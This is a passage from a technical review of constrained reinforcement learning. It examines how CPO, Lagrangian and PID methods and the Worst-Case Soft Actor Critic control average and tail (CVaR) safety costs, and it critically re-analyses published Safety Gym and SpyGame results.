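The averages use states that the old policy visited and actions that the new policy would choose. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed, and δ is its maximum allowed value. Here J_C is a discounted cost. The second line predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's data, and the prediction is reliable only if the two policies are similar.

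For a neural network with thousands of weights, CPO simplifies the problem further by treating reward and cost as linear in the change of weights and the divergence as quadratic. This leaves a small problem that it can solve directly. If the ordinary reward-increasing step would keep the cost within the limit, CPO takes it. If not, CPO adjusts the step until the predicted cost is within the limit. When no nearby policy meets the limit, it takes a step that only reduces cost. It then checks the step against the sampled data and shortens it if necessary.

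Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves the problem above exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. The bound is loose at the settings common in continuous control. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400 ε. Discounted cost is at most 100 here, so the bound excludes nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would meet the limit every time, but they expect its steps to be too small to be practical.

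### Policies with the same mean and different tails

A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode has the same mean cost as the 90/10 policy, which has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest. With a budget of 25, J_C − d is 10 − 25 = −15 for both policies, so with η = 0.01 the expected change in the multiplier is −0.15 for both. CPO also calculates that both are 15 units under budget.

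If each update uses 30 episodes, the measured mean is always 10 for the first policy, while for the second it varies around 10 with a standard deviation of about 5.5. The second policy's batch mean exceeds the budget of 25 only when at least eight of the 30 episodes are bad, which happens in fewer than 1% of batches. The multiplier therefore falls in nearly every update, even though the policy's CVaR at α = 0.1 is four times the budget.

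The policy step has the same limitation. Removing one unit of cost from every episode and removing 100 units from one episode in a hundred both lower the mean by 1, so they improve the Lagrangian objective equally. Yang and colleagues add that if two policies both meet the average limit, these methods favor the one with the higher return, however much its cost varies from episode to episode.

### Why training can miss even the average limit

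In theory, some multiplier λ* gives the unconstrained problem the same solution as the constrained one, and gradual updates converge to it. As Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, the proofs rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. Many policies may then violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Training with neural networks departs further from the theory because the policy is only partly optimised when the multiplier changes, the cost estimates contain errors, and training stops after a fixed number of steps.

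Stooke and colleagues explain why the multiplier tends to oscillate. It is a running sum of past excesses over the limit, so it rises while cost is above the limit and peaks when cost has fallen back to it. The penalty is then at its strongest, so cost keeps falling, now below the limit. The multiplier shrinks until cost climbs back to the limit, where the penalty is at its weakest and cost overshoots again. In one of their runs on DoggoButton1, with a limit of 200, cost and multiplier oscillated this way throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

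Their remedy comes from industrial control, where engineers add two terms to such a running sum. The proportional–integral–derivative (PID) rule is

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D Δ),

where e is the current excess J_C − d, I is the accumulated excess and Δ is the latest rise in cost. The first term responds to a violation at once, and the last can raise the penalty before cost reaches the budget. In the DoggoButton1 example the new rule damped the oscillations. It also adds settings to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) notes.

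Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared fixed multipliers, the plain update and the PID rule in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For each task they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers and ten seeds per value, for 35 million steps per run. To make the multipliers comparable across tasks, they rescaled the gradients so that reward and cost had equal influence at λ = 1. A designer could not have guessed the best fixed multiplier from the task or the cost limit. With a limit of 25, it was 0.73 on PointPush1, 2.31 on PointGoal1 and 4.33 on PointButton1. Tightening the limit to 10 on PointGoal1 doubled it to 4.67.

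A well-chosen fixed multiplier did not guarantee the intended cost either. On PointCircle1, where the robot earns reward for circling, the fixed multiplier selected for a limit of 25 gave a mean cost of 4.75. On PointButton1 and PointPush1, the plain automatic update did better than the best fixed value. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to learning taking a different path when the penalty varies.

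Neither automatic rule was consistently better. On three of the four running tasks, at least one of the three approaches had a mean cost above the limit of 25 in the last 5% of training: 26.6 on Hopper, 27.8 on Ant and 29.8 on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah all three means were within the limit, but one mean of 16.8 had a standard deviation of 28.3, so single runs could still exceed it. The comparison used only one PID setting, with the derivative term switched off, so it does not fully test the remedy Stooke and colleagues proposed. It does show that replacing the update rule is not enough without tuning.

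*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes an update that estimates disturbances during training, because the plain and PID rules are sensitive to their settings. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), starts from the fact that L is a straight line in λ. For a fixed policy, the exact best response is therefore always either the largest permitted multiplier, when cost is over budget, or zero, when it is under. Small gradient steps soften the switching between these two values, while Yu and colleagues' rule avoids it even in the exact solution. Their rule met the mean-cost budget in all six of their settings.

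Errors in the cost critic cause a different problem, which no update rule can correct by itself. In SAC-Lagrangian, the critic both guides the policy and sets the multiplier, so a critic that underestimates cost also lowers the penalty that would have corrected the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) found that this bias was large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, and instead adjusted the multiplier using the actual undiscounted cost of each training episode.

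CPO avoids the accumulated multiplier but still depends on sampled advantages and a linear approximation of cost. The benchmark study *GUARD* (2023) found that Lagrangian methods were generally safer than CPO and its relatives. The CPO family kept reward close to that of unconstrained training but compromised safety, particularly in tasks with many state and action dimensions. This ranking concerns average cost, since neither family has a mechanism for controlling the tail of the cost distribution.

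### Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic

Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) replaces the cost critic in SAC-Lagrangian with one that predicts the mean and variance of future cost for each state and action, then calculates CVaR from them. Because SAC-Lagrangian is the special case of WCSAC with α = 1, comparing them can isolate the effect of switching from average cost to CVaR better than comparing unrelated algorithms.

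The mean follows the usual recursion: the predicted cost now is the immediate cost plus γ times the predicted cost at the next step,

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[Q_c(s′, a′)].

The variance has a recursion of its own, which Yang and colleagues write with five terms. Substituting the first equation reduces it to

V_c(s, a) = γ² ( E[V_c(s′, a′)] + Var[Q_c(s′, a′)] ).

Future cost is uncertain because the next step may lead to a better or worse state, and because what happens after that step is also random. One network learns the mean of the future cost, and another learns its variance. The first network's error is the squared difference between the predicted and target means, and the second's is the squared difference between the predicted and target standard deviations.

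If future cost follows a bell curve, its CVaR has the closed form

Γ(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α] × √V_c(s, a),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹(α) is its α-quantile. The factor in square brackets is about 1.75 for α = 0.1, 0.80 for α = 0.5 and 0.20 for α = 0.9. At α = 1 it is zero, which leaves the mean.

WCSAC replaces SAC-Lagrangian's Q_c with Γ in both the policy loss and the multiplier loss. The policy minimises the average of β log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a) + λ Γ(s, a), and the multiplier minimises the average of λ (d − Γ(s, a)). If only the multiplier loss used Γ, the penalty would rise when the tail was too heavy, but the policy could respond only by lowering mean cost. With Γ in the policy loss as well, the policy can also reduce its loss by choosing actions with more predictable costs. At α = 0.1, reducing the standard deviation by 1 lowers Γ as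 much as reducing the mean by 1.75.

Formally, Γ must stay within the budget at every step, but the multiplier's loss averages over states from the replay buffer, so states with a low Γ can offset states with a high one. The buffer also includes states that earlier policies visited. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, acknowledge that the constraint properly applies to starting states. They justify using buffer states instead by the strong discounting and the length of the episodes. They also usually give the multiplier a higher learning rate than the other components, because a slow multiplier did not make the policy safe quickly enough. The convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume that the multiplier learns more slowly than the other components, and Yang and colleagues offer no proof for WCSAC.

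Because the critic predicts discounted cost, WCSAC needs a discounted budget. Yang and colleagues use

d_γ = d (1 − γ^T) / ((1 − γ) T),

where T is the maximum episode length. For d = 25, γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, this gives the earlier figure of about 2.5. Even when cost accumulates evenly, the conversion matches only the means.

Suppose each step has a 1.77% chance of being a violation, independently of the others. Episode cost then has a mean of 17.7 and a standard deviation of 4.2, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 25, exactly on budget. The discounted cost has a mean of 1.77 and a standard deviation of 0.93, and the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 3.4, well above the discounted budget of 2.5. The relative spread is larger because discounting puts most of the weight on the next hundred or so steps, so random variation averages out less. For such a policy, WCSAC would keep raising the penalty even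 though the episodes already meet the tail limit. Some of a tail method's caution may therefore come from the way it converts the budget.

### Where the Gaussian form fails

The closed-form CVaR can be wrong even if the critic predicts the mean and variance perfectly. The 90/10 policy has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives 10 + 1.75 × 30, or about 63, but the true CVaR is 100. With a budget of 70, WCSAC would accept the policy and lower its penalty.

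The size and direction of the error depend on the shape of the distribution. The table leaves out discounting and compares the two values at α = 0.1.

| Episode cost | Mean | Standard deviation | Gaussian CVaR | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 90%, 100 in 10% | 10 | 30 | 63 | 100 |
| exponential distribution | 25 | 25 | 69 | 83 |
| 0 in 50%, 40 in 50% | 20 | 20 | 55 | 40 |
| 0 in 99%, 1,000 in 1% | 10 | 99 | 185 | 100 |

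The 90/10 policy is the worst case for the formula. No distribution with mean m and standard deviation s has a CVaR above m + s √((1 − α)/α), and the policy reaches this bound, which here is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100. A factor of 3 instead of 1.75 would protect against every possible distribution shape, but it would add much more caution when the distribution is close to Gaussian. The Cantelli method of Tangri and Calliess applies a related bound to the probability of a violation.

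In the last two rows the formula overestimates the tail. It gives the third policy a CVaR of 55, although that policy's cost never exceeds 40. An overestimate does not make the robot less safe, but it can make the agent give up reward to reduce a risk that does not exist. The error also depends on the tail fraction. At α = 0.5, the formula gives 34 for the 90/10 policy, whose true CVaR at that level is 20. A Gaussian critic that overestimates the tail at α = 0.5 can therefore still underestimate the worst tenth.

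### The quantile critic

In their 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues replace the two Gaussian networks with an implicit quantile network. This network takes a state, an action and a number u between 0 and 1, and predicts the u-quantile of future cost, q(s, a, u). Since u can take any value in that range, the network can represent distributions that are skewed or have several peaks.

To train it, the algorithm takes a step from the replay buffer and draws several random values of u and u′. For each pair it calculates the error

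δ = c + γ q(s′, a′, u′) − q(s, a, u),

which is positive when the prediction is too low. The loss is

|u − 1{δ < 0}| × H(δ) / h,

where 1{δ < 0} is 1 if the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. H is the Huber function: δ²/2 for errors up to a threshold h, and h(|δ| − h/2) for larger ones.

The first factor makes the network learn quantiles. At u = 0.9, a prediction that is too low gets a weight of 0.9 and one that is too high gets 0.1. For errors well beyond the threshold, the gradients from the two kinds of error cancel when nine times as many targets lie below the prediction as above it, which defines the 90% quantile.

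CVaR is then the average of the network's predictions in the upper tail. The algorithm draws K values of u between 1 − α and 1 and calculates

Γ(s, a) = (1/K) Σ q(s, a, u_k).

A perfect quantile critic predicts 100 for every u above 0.9 in the 90/10 case, so the estimate is 100, as it should be.

The Huber function makes training smoother, but it squares small errors, which biases predictions in the tail towards the mean. Yang and colleagues warn that this bias grows with the threshold h, below which errors are squared. They set h = 1, which is not small relative to a discounted budget of 2.5, and leave the size of the effect to later research. The upper quantiles are also the hardest to learn because they depend on the rarest costs in the data.

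Modeling the cost distribution more accurately can also improve the signal used to update the multiplier. In the more complex navigation tasks, the multipliers of the Gaussian versions quickly settled at low values while the policies still exceeded the cost budget. This also happened at α = 1, where the method is SAC-Lagrangian and uses only the mean, so a wrong tail shape cannot explain it. The quantile critic's advantage in these tasks may therefore come partly from better predictions of average cost.

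Both critics predict cost separately for each state, so even a perfect quantile critic can underestimate the tail of the cost distribution across episodes, as in the earlier example where one layout in ten was bad.

### Estimating CVaR from whole episodes

A third route works with the total cost of each episode and needs no distributional critic. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula from the first section, in which CVaR is the lowest value, over all thresholds ν, of

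F(ν) = ν + (1/α) E[max(C − ν, 0)].

The second term counts only the part of each episode's cost above ν. Raising ν by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(C > ν)/α times as much. The two effects cancel when P(C > ν) = α, so for a smooth distribution the best threshold is the value at risk. At that threshold, F is the average cost of the worst episodes, because it adds the value at risk to the average amount by which those episodes exceed it.

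A policy meets the CVaR limit if and only if some ν makes F(ν) at most d. Training can therefore treat ν as one more adjustable number, next to the policy and the multiplier. From a batch of episodes, the algorithm

- raises ν if more than a share α of episodes cost more than ν, and lowers it if fewer do;
- raises λ if the estimate of F(ν) exceeds d, and lowers it otherwise;
- changes the policy to increase return minus (λ/α) max(C − ν, 0).

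With α = 0.1, λ = 1 and ν = 20, an episode with a cost of 20 has no penalty and one with a cost of 50 has a penalty of 300. With the same multiplier, the penalties in an average-cost method would be 20 and 50. Chow and colleagues used the first kind of penalty in 2015, but with a single cost signal. They minimised its mean while limiting its CVaR, instead of keeping reward and safety cost separate.

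This approach directly measures the tail across episodes, including the part caused by bad layouts. It works on undiscounted totals and does not assume a bell curve. Its weakness is that few episodes carry information. In a batch of 30 with α = 0.1, about three episodes exceed the threshold, and each gets ten times its ordinary weight in the policy update.

When high-cost episodes are rare, the CVaR estimate used to update the multiplier varies widely between batches. If a policy has a cost of 1,000 in 1% of episodes and zero otherwise, 74% of 30-episode batches contain no bad episode. In those batches, the estimated CVaR is zero and the penalty falls. A batch with one bad episode gives an estimate of 333 for the worst 10% of episodes, more than three times the true value of 100, and the penalty jumps. Larger batches reduce these swings but allow fewer policy updates for the same amount of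 simulation. A distributional critic can instead reuse old experience, but it cannot learn about kinds of accidents that are missing from the buffer.

The penalty also makes the right action depend on what has already happened in the episode. Each further violation adds nothing to the penalty below the threshold and λ/α above it. A robot that observes only its position and surroundings has to behave the same way in both cases, because its observations don't show which side of the threshold it is on. Methods that add the accumulated cost or the remaining budget to those observations let the robot act differently in each case.

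## What did the Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic experiments find?

Two papers by the inventors of Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) compared it with SAC-Lagrangian, its special case at α = 1. The first, a 2021 conference paper, used the Gaussian critic. The second, a longer article published online in June 2022, added the quantile critic.

### The 2021 study

Yang and colleagues built two navigation tasks on Safety Gym. In both, the Point robot drives to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazard. StaticEnv has one hazard and one goal, and only the robot's starting position changes between episodes. DynamicEnv has several hazards, and the positions of the hazards and the goal change every episode. The cost limit was 15 per episode of at most 1,000 steps. Every method trained for three million steps on each of three seeds, and each final policy then ran 100 test episodes.

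The published test results cover only StaticEnv. In the table, CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average cost of the worst 30 of the 300 episodes.

| Method | Mean cost | CVaR at the α used in training | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | – | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO (average limit) | 16.3 | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian (α = 1) | 14.3 | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
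| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

WCSAC met the limit set for each of the three values of α, but only training at α = 0.1 brought the worst tenth of episodes within the budget of 15. Return fell as α shrank. In the recorded paths, the robot trained with unconstrained SAC took the shortest route, straight through the hazard. With SAC-Lagrangian, CPO and WCSAC at α = 0.9, it took some risk for a higher return, while with WCSAC at α = 0.1 it kept well away from the hazard.

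SAC-Lagrangian's worst 30 episodes contain about 4,250 of the roughly 4,290 violating steps in all 300 episodes. The other 270 have an average cost of about 0.1. This pattern is close to that of the 90/10 policy from the first section. SAC-Lagrangian's tail is also 2.5 times as heavy as that of SAC, which had no safety limit.

An average-cost limit allows such a tail, but that doesn't explain why training produced one. StaticEnv deducts 0.2 from the reward at every step, so a robot that spends 142 steps in a hazard loses return as well as breaking the limit, and is probably stuck. Yang and colleagues saw SAC-Lagrangian robots get stuck in the hazard early in training, and a policy that acted at random had an average cost of 432 in its worst tenth of episodes. If one of the three SAC-Lagrangian policies kept this fault, it could account for all 30 bad episodes, because Yang and colleagues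 pooled the seeds before sorting the costs. The published figures don't separate the seeds, so they don't show whether this happened.

Getting stuck would also explain how WCSAC at α = 0.9 had both lower cost and higher return than SAC-Lagrangian. WCSAC spent about ten fewer steps per episode in the hazard, which avoided about 2 units of step deductions, several times its 0.29 advantage in return. Its policies also satisfy SAC-Lagrangian's limit, since their mean cost is far below 15, so a SAC-Lagrangian run that had solved its problem well would have found policies with at least as much return. The comparison therefore shows a failure of training as well as a weakness of the average limit, and it isn't evidence that agents can meet a tail limit without losing return.

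### How much of the improvement came from the tail limit?

A CVaR limit at α = 0.9 is nearly a limit on average cost. CVaR at this level cannot exceed the mean divided by 0.9, so any policy with a mean cost of 13.5 or less meets the limit of 15. Moving from α = 1 to α = 0.9 should therefore require at most a 10% reduction in mean cost. But WCSAC's mean cost was 71% below SAC-Lagrangian's, and its CVaR of 4.6 was less than a third of the limit. SAC's return of 0.97 suggests that the robot could have achieved a higher return at a higher cost while staying within the limit.

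The Gaussian formula may account for some of this excess caution. SAC-Lagrangian's test costs have a standard deviation of at least 42, because a few episodes account for nearly all the cost. At α = 0.9 the formula adds about a fifth of the standard deviation to the mean, which gives a CVaR of at least 22.6, compared with a measured value of 15.9. A Gaussian critic would therefore treat such a policy as far over budget when it was only slightly over. But the same calculation doesn't put WCSAC's final policies near the limit, so discounting, errors in the critic or chance differences between three seeds must also have contributed. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the ORAC paper, later observed in a small grid world that such conservatism can keep policies from reaching the correct risk-averse solution.

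With WCSAC at α = 0.5 and α = 0.1, as with SAC-Lagrangian, nearly all the remaining cost comes from the worst tenth of episodes. In all three cases, the mean cost of those episodes is about ten times the overall mean, the highest ratio possible for that fraction. WCSAC lowered the cost of bad episodes or made them rarer, but it did not make costs more even relative to their mean. At α = 0.1, its mean cost of 1.4 is low enough to guarantee a CVaR within 15 whatever the distribution, so an average limit of 1.5 might have worked as well.

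Sampling error makes the stricter settings hard to compare. The CVaR of 14.3 at α = 0.1 has a standard error of at least about 2.5 by the formula given earlier, so the true value could easily be above 15. The difference between 17.9 and 14.3 is also within sampling error. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced return by 0.62 but may not have made the tail lighter. SAC-Lagrangian's 141.8 is much too far above these values for sampling error within the tests to explain, although three seeds are too few to estimate reliably how often SAC-Lagrangian would end up with such a tail.

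CPO missed even the average limit, with a mean cost of 16.3, but the preprint lists it among the methods that converged to policies within the constraint. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes both WCSAC studies, corrects this by excluding CPO. For DynamicEnv, the study gives only training curves for return, mean cost and cost rate, so it does not report tail costs when layouts vary.

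### The SpyGame test

The 2022 article first compares the two critics on SpyGame, a toy problem with a simple cost distribution. An agency sends a spy on a series of missions, and on each one the spy chooses a number a between 0 and 1. A higher a brings more information, which is the reward, but leaves more traces, which are the cost. The reward is uniformly distributed between −0.25 + a and 0.75 + a + 0.5a², and the cost between 0.5a and 1.5a.

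Yang and colleagues made two versions of the spy environment. In Spy-Unimodal, every spy completes 100 missions and the cost budget is 25. Total cost is the sum of many independent amounts, so it closely follows a bell curve. In Spy-Bimodal, the budget is 15, and a spy retires after five missions unless the average reward so far exceeds 0.15. Total cost therefore has two peaks, one at low cost for spies who retire early and one at high cost for those who continue. Each policy trained for only 30,000 steps and then ran for 10,000 test episodes, enough to measure the tail much more precisely than in the robot experiments.

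The average and tail limits require almost the same behaviour in Spy-Unimodal. A spy who always chooses a = 0.25 has a mean cost of 25 with a standard deviation of 0.72, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 26.3. Choosing 0.238 instead lowers the CVaR to 25 and the expected return from 51.6 to 50.2. Both critics kept CVaR within the budget at every tail fraction tested. As α shrank, CVaR fell further below the budget, more so with the Gaussian critic than with the quantile critic, which reduced the return more than the limit required.

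In Spy-Bimodal, the Gaussian critic met its limit for α between 0.7 and 1 but exceeded it at smaller values, and the excess grew as α fell. The quantile critic stayed within the limit throughout. The Gaussian critic's overshoot was moderate, since Yang plots the results, from five runs per setting, on an axis that ends at about 19, and the limit was 15.

Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the bell curve, which underestimates the tail when a small share of episodes has very high costs. In Spy-Bimodal, however, the smaller peak is the low-cost one. Even a spy who always chooses a = 0 has a 77.5% chance of continuing past the fifth mission, and a higher a raises that chance, so most episodes fall in the high-cost peak.

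If 10% of spies retire early with a cost of 1 and the other 90% finish with a cost of 15, the mean is 13.6 and the standard deviation is 4.2. The Gaussian formula then gives a CVaR of 21 at α = 0.1, but the true value is 15. A Gaussian critic that had learned the mean and variance correctly would therefore have been too cautious, whereas the one in the experiment was not cautious enough. The cause is more likely to be errors in the learned mean or variance, or the averaging of predictions over states in the replay buffer. SpyGame shows that the quantile critic controlled the tail better on a two-peaked distribution, but it doesn't establish that the Gaussian assumption caused the difference.

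### Three tasks with ten seeds

For the main experiments in their 2022 article, Yang and colleagues used Safety Gym again, with ten seeds and 100 test episodes per seed. On StaticEnv, they set a budget of 8, removed the 0.2 deduction per step, and trained for 1.5 million steps. On the standard tasks PointGoal1 and CarButton1, they set a budget of 25 and trained for 4.5 million steps. They trained the tail methods at α = 0.5, so the limit applied to the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

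Each cell gives mean cost, CVaR at α = 0.5 and mean return, in that order.

| Method | StaticEnv (budget 8) | PointGoal1 (budget 25) | CarButton1 (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 18.53 / 19.11 / 0.87 | 62.77 / 71.59 / 28.85 | 201.06 / 247.13 / 21.36 |
| CPO | 9.25 / 14.71 / −0.63 | 42.99 / 50.39 / 21.48 | 80.16 / 116.31 / 3.62 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6.31 / 8.93 / −0.76 | 24.47 / 30.11 / 17.81 | 26.18 / 35.09 / 0.45 |
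| Gaussian critic, α = 1 | 8.04 / 13.42 / 0.75 | 40.39 / 61.19 / 23.08 | 65.03 / 80.86 / 11.45 |
| Gaussian critic, α = 0.5 | 6.16 / 7.30 / 0.66 | 37.23 / 38.29 / 19.50 | 58.51 / 62.97 / 7.06 |
| Quantile critic, α = 1 | 7.83 / 9.61 / 0.46 | 23.41 / 28.74 / 15.46 | 24.02 / 32.34 / 1.40 |
| Quantile critic, α = 0.5 | 5.10 / 7.18 / 0.40 | 20.80 / 22.60 / 9.23 | 15.95 / 20.13 / 0.64 |

Only the quantile critic at α = 0.5 met the CVaR limit on all three tasks. The Gaussian critic met it only on StaticEnv, where it earned more return than the quantile critic at almost the same tail cost. Its CVaR was 1.5 times the budget on PointGoal1 and 2.5 times on CarButton1. Its mean cost was also over budget on both tasks, so it would have failed an average-cost limit there.

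Limiting tail risk greatly reduced return on the harder tasks. With the quantile critic on PointGoal1, moving from α = 1 to α = 0.5 lowered CVaR by 21% and return by 40%, from 15.46 to 9.23. On CarButton1, it lowered return from 1.40 to 0.64, compared with 21.36 for the unconstrained robot. At 3% of the unconstrained return, the robot was hardly doing the task, so its low cost is weak evidence about whether the method can make button-pressing safe. On StaticEnv, the same change lowered return by only 0.06.

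PPO-Lagrangian limits only mean cost, but it controlled the tail better than the Gaussian tail method on both harder tasks. Its CVaR was 30.11 against 38.29 on PointGoal1 and 35.09 against 62.97 on CarButton1, though its return was lower on both. It met the average limit on StaticEnv and PointGoal1 and narrowly missed it on CarButton1. Controlling the mean reliably can therefore matter more than which tail criterion is used.

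CPO exceeded the average limit on every task. Yang and colleagues suggest that its approximations may be too inaccurate for environments harder than those its inventors tested it in. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which cannot reuse old episodes, also trained for less than half as many steps here as in Ray and colleagues' experiments on Point and Car tasks. Comparing two values of α with the same critic avoids this problem.

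### A discrepancy in the tail figures

Yang and colleagues describe their CVaR as the average cost of the worst 500 of the 1,000 test episodes. If so, the mean cost and the CVaR together determine the average cost of the other 500. For the Gaussian critic at α = 0.5 on PointGoal1, that average is

2 × 37.23 − 38.29 = 36.17.

The better and worse halves would then differ by only about two violating steps per episode, even though the layout changes each episode. No episode in the better half could cost more than 38.29, so at most about 80 of the 1,000 episodes could be within the budget of 25. Yet Yang and colleagues, discussing histograms of the same test data, write that this method produces "some unsafe trajectories" and that such trajectories are much less likely.

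The figures for SAC on StaticEnv raise the same doubt. In the 2021 study, the better half of SAC's episodes had an average cost of about 0.6, which is plausible because the direct route from many starting positions misses the single hazard. In the 2022 table, it is 17.95, almost as high as the average for the worse half. The change in reward between the studies seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

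One possible explanation is that the calculation averaged the 100 episodes of each seed before sorting, so the reported CVaR describes the worst five training runs instead of the worst 500 episodes. This is a conjecture, and it contradicts the published description. If it is right, the table understates the CVaR across individual episodes, because averaging within a seed lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. The quantile critic's margins on StaticEnv and PointGoal1 are only about 10%, so it might not meet the limit there under the stated definition. The mean costs and returns would not change.

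### The published claims

Yang and colleagues claim in their 2021 abstract that WCSAC controls risk better than methods that limit expected cost. Their StaticEnv table supports this, since WCSAC had a lighter cost tail than both SAC-Lagrangian and CPO at every α. However, the evidence is narrower than the claim because the tail measurements come from one simple task and three seeds. CPO is the more informative comparison because its policies show no sign of SAC-Lagrangian's extreme episodes. At α = 0.9, WCSAC's cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 31.4, compared with 58.3 for CPO, but its return was a third lower.

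According to the 2022 abstract, the method produces policies whose "worst-case performance satisfies the constraints". On the Safety Gym tasks, worst-case performance is measured as the average cost of the worst half of episodes. The average for the worst tenth can be up to five times as high. The quantile critic's worst-half average on PointGoal1 is 22.60, so its worst-tenth average could be as high as 113. The article uses the worst tenth (α = 0.1) in SpyGame and in drawings of the robot's paths on StaticEnv, but it reports no costs at that level for any robot task.

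Yang and colleagues conclude in the article that both critics control risk better than expectation-based methods, but also that the Gaussian version does not improve safety in complex environments. Yang's thesis repeats the first claim, but PPO-Lagrangian's results contradict it for the Gaussian version on PointGoal1 and CarButton1. The second claim is too negative in one respect, because the Gaussian critic's reported CVaR on PointGoal1 fell from 61.19 at α = 1 to 38.29 at α = 0.5 while its mean cost barely changed. This drop would be the clearest evidence in either study that a tail criterion reduces the tail itself, but the CVaR figures are doubtful.

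In a short workshop paper, *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) call the quantile version the safest of the methods they compared on a Safety Gym navigation task. Their graph plots average cost during training, not tail cost. In the journal paper's table, the quantile critic at α = 0.5 also ranks safest on PointGoal1, with the lowest mean cost and the lowest CVaR, but it has the lowest return of all seven methods. Both WCSAC studies tested robots only on navigation, and a re-test on running tasks followed in 2026.

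## Have later CVaR-constrained methods repeated the result?

Researchers have since built several more training methods around CVaR, and two of the newer papers also re-ran WCSAC. Some of the experiments in this later work compare a method that limits tail cost with one that limits average cost, which tests whether the tail limit helps. Others compare two methods with the same tail limit, so they test a different change, such as a better way to explore.

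### Re-tests of Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic

In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy and colleagues compare SAC-Lagrangian, WCSAC and their own method, ORAC. Their experiments are the closest match to the original ones. The tasks were the shortened PointGoal1 and PointButton1 described earlier, with a budget of 10. They trained each method for five million steps on each of ten seeds and tested each final policy for 100 episodes. Each cell gives return, mean cost, and CVaR at α = 0.5 and α = 0.25, in that order.

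| Method | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian (average limit) | 35.1 / 15.5 / 25.4 / 31.0 | 14.6 / 19.7 / 29.4 / 36.1 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8 / 5.0 / 8.7 / 11.9 | 14.2 / 6.7 / 11.9 / 16.5 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2 / 4.9 / 8.9 / 12.4 | 13.9 / 5.4 / 9.6 / 13.2 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 / 3.9 / 7.2 / 10.6 | 10.1 / 4.7 / 8.3 / 11.4 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 / 3.9 / 7.2 / 10.0 | 11.2 / 4.7 / 8.7 / 12.7 |

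All the policies trained with a tail limit had much lighter cost tails than SAC-Lagrangian. At α = 0.5, WCSAC cut the average cost of the worst half of episodes by 66% on PointGoal1 and 60% on PointButton1, while return fell by only 4% and 3%. The stricter α = 0.25 reduced return more, particularly on PointButton1, where it fell from 14.2 to 10.1.

However, SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its own average limit on both tasks, with mean costs of 15.5 and 19.7 against a budget of 10. The table therefore compares policies that met or narrowly missed their tail limits with policies that missed their average limit. An average-cost method that kept to its budget would probably have had a lighter tail and a lower return than SAC-Lagrangian, so the safety gain from tail limits and the loss of return could both be smaller than they appear here. Besides the type of limit, the methods may also differ in their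 number of cost critics. McCarthy and colleagues gave WCSAC and ORAC five each but don't state the number for SAC-Lagrangian.

The WCSAC in this table is also a modified version of the 2022 algorithm. McCarthy and colleagues replaced the original's averaging of upper quantiles with a calculation based on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which an outer loop searches for a good threshold. They compared the two versions at α = 0.5 on five seeds. The original had a CVaR of 14.3 on PointGoal1 and 25.8 on PointButton1, compared with 9.0 and 13.0 for the replacement. On PointButton1, the original's mean cost of 14.8 also exceeded the budget.

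In Yang and colleagues' 2022 test, the quantile critic kept CVaR about 10% below its limit on PointGoal1. In the re-test it exceeded the limit by 43%. The altered task and different implementation may explain part of the difference, but the re-test doesn't confirm that the method reliably meets its limit. Even the original version, though, had a lighter tail than SAC-Lagrangian on both tasks in the re-test.

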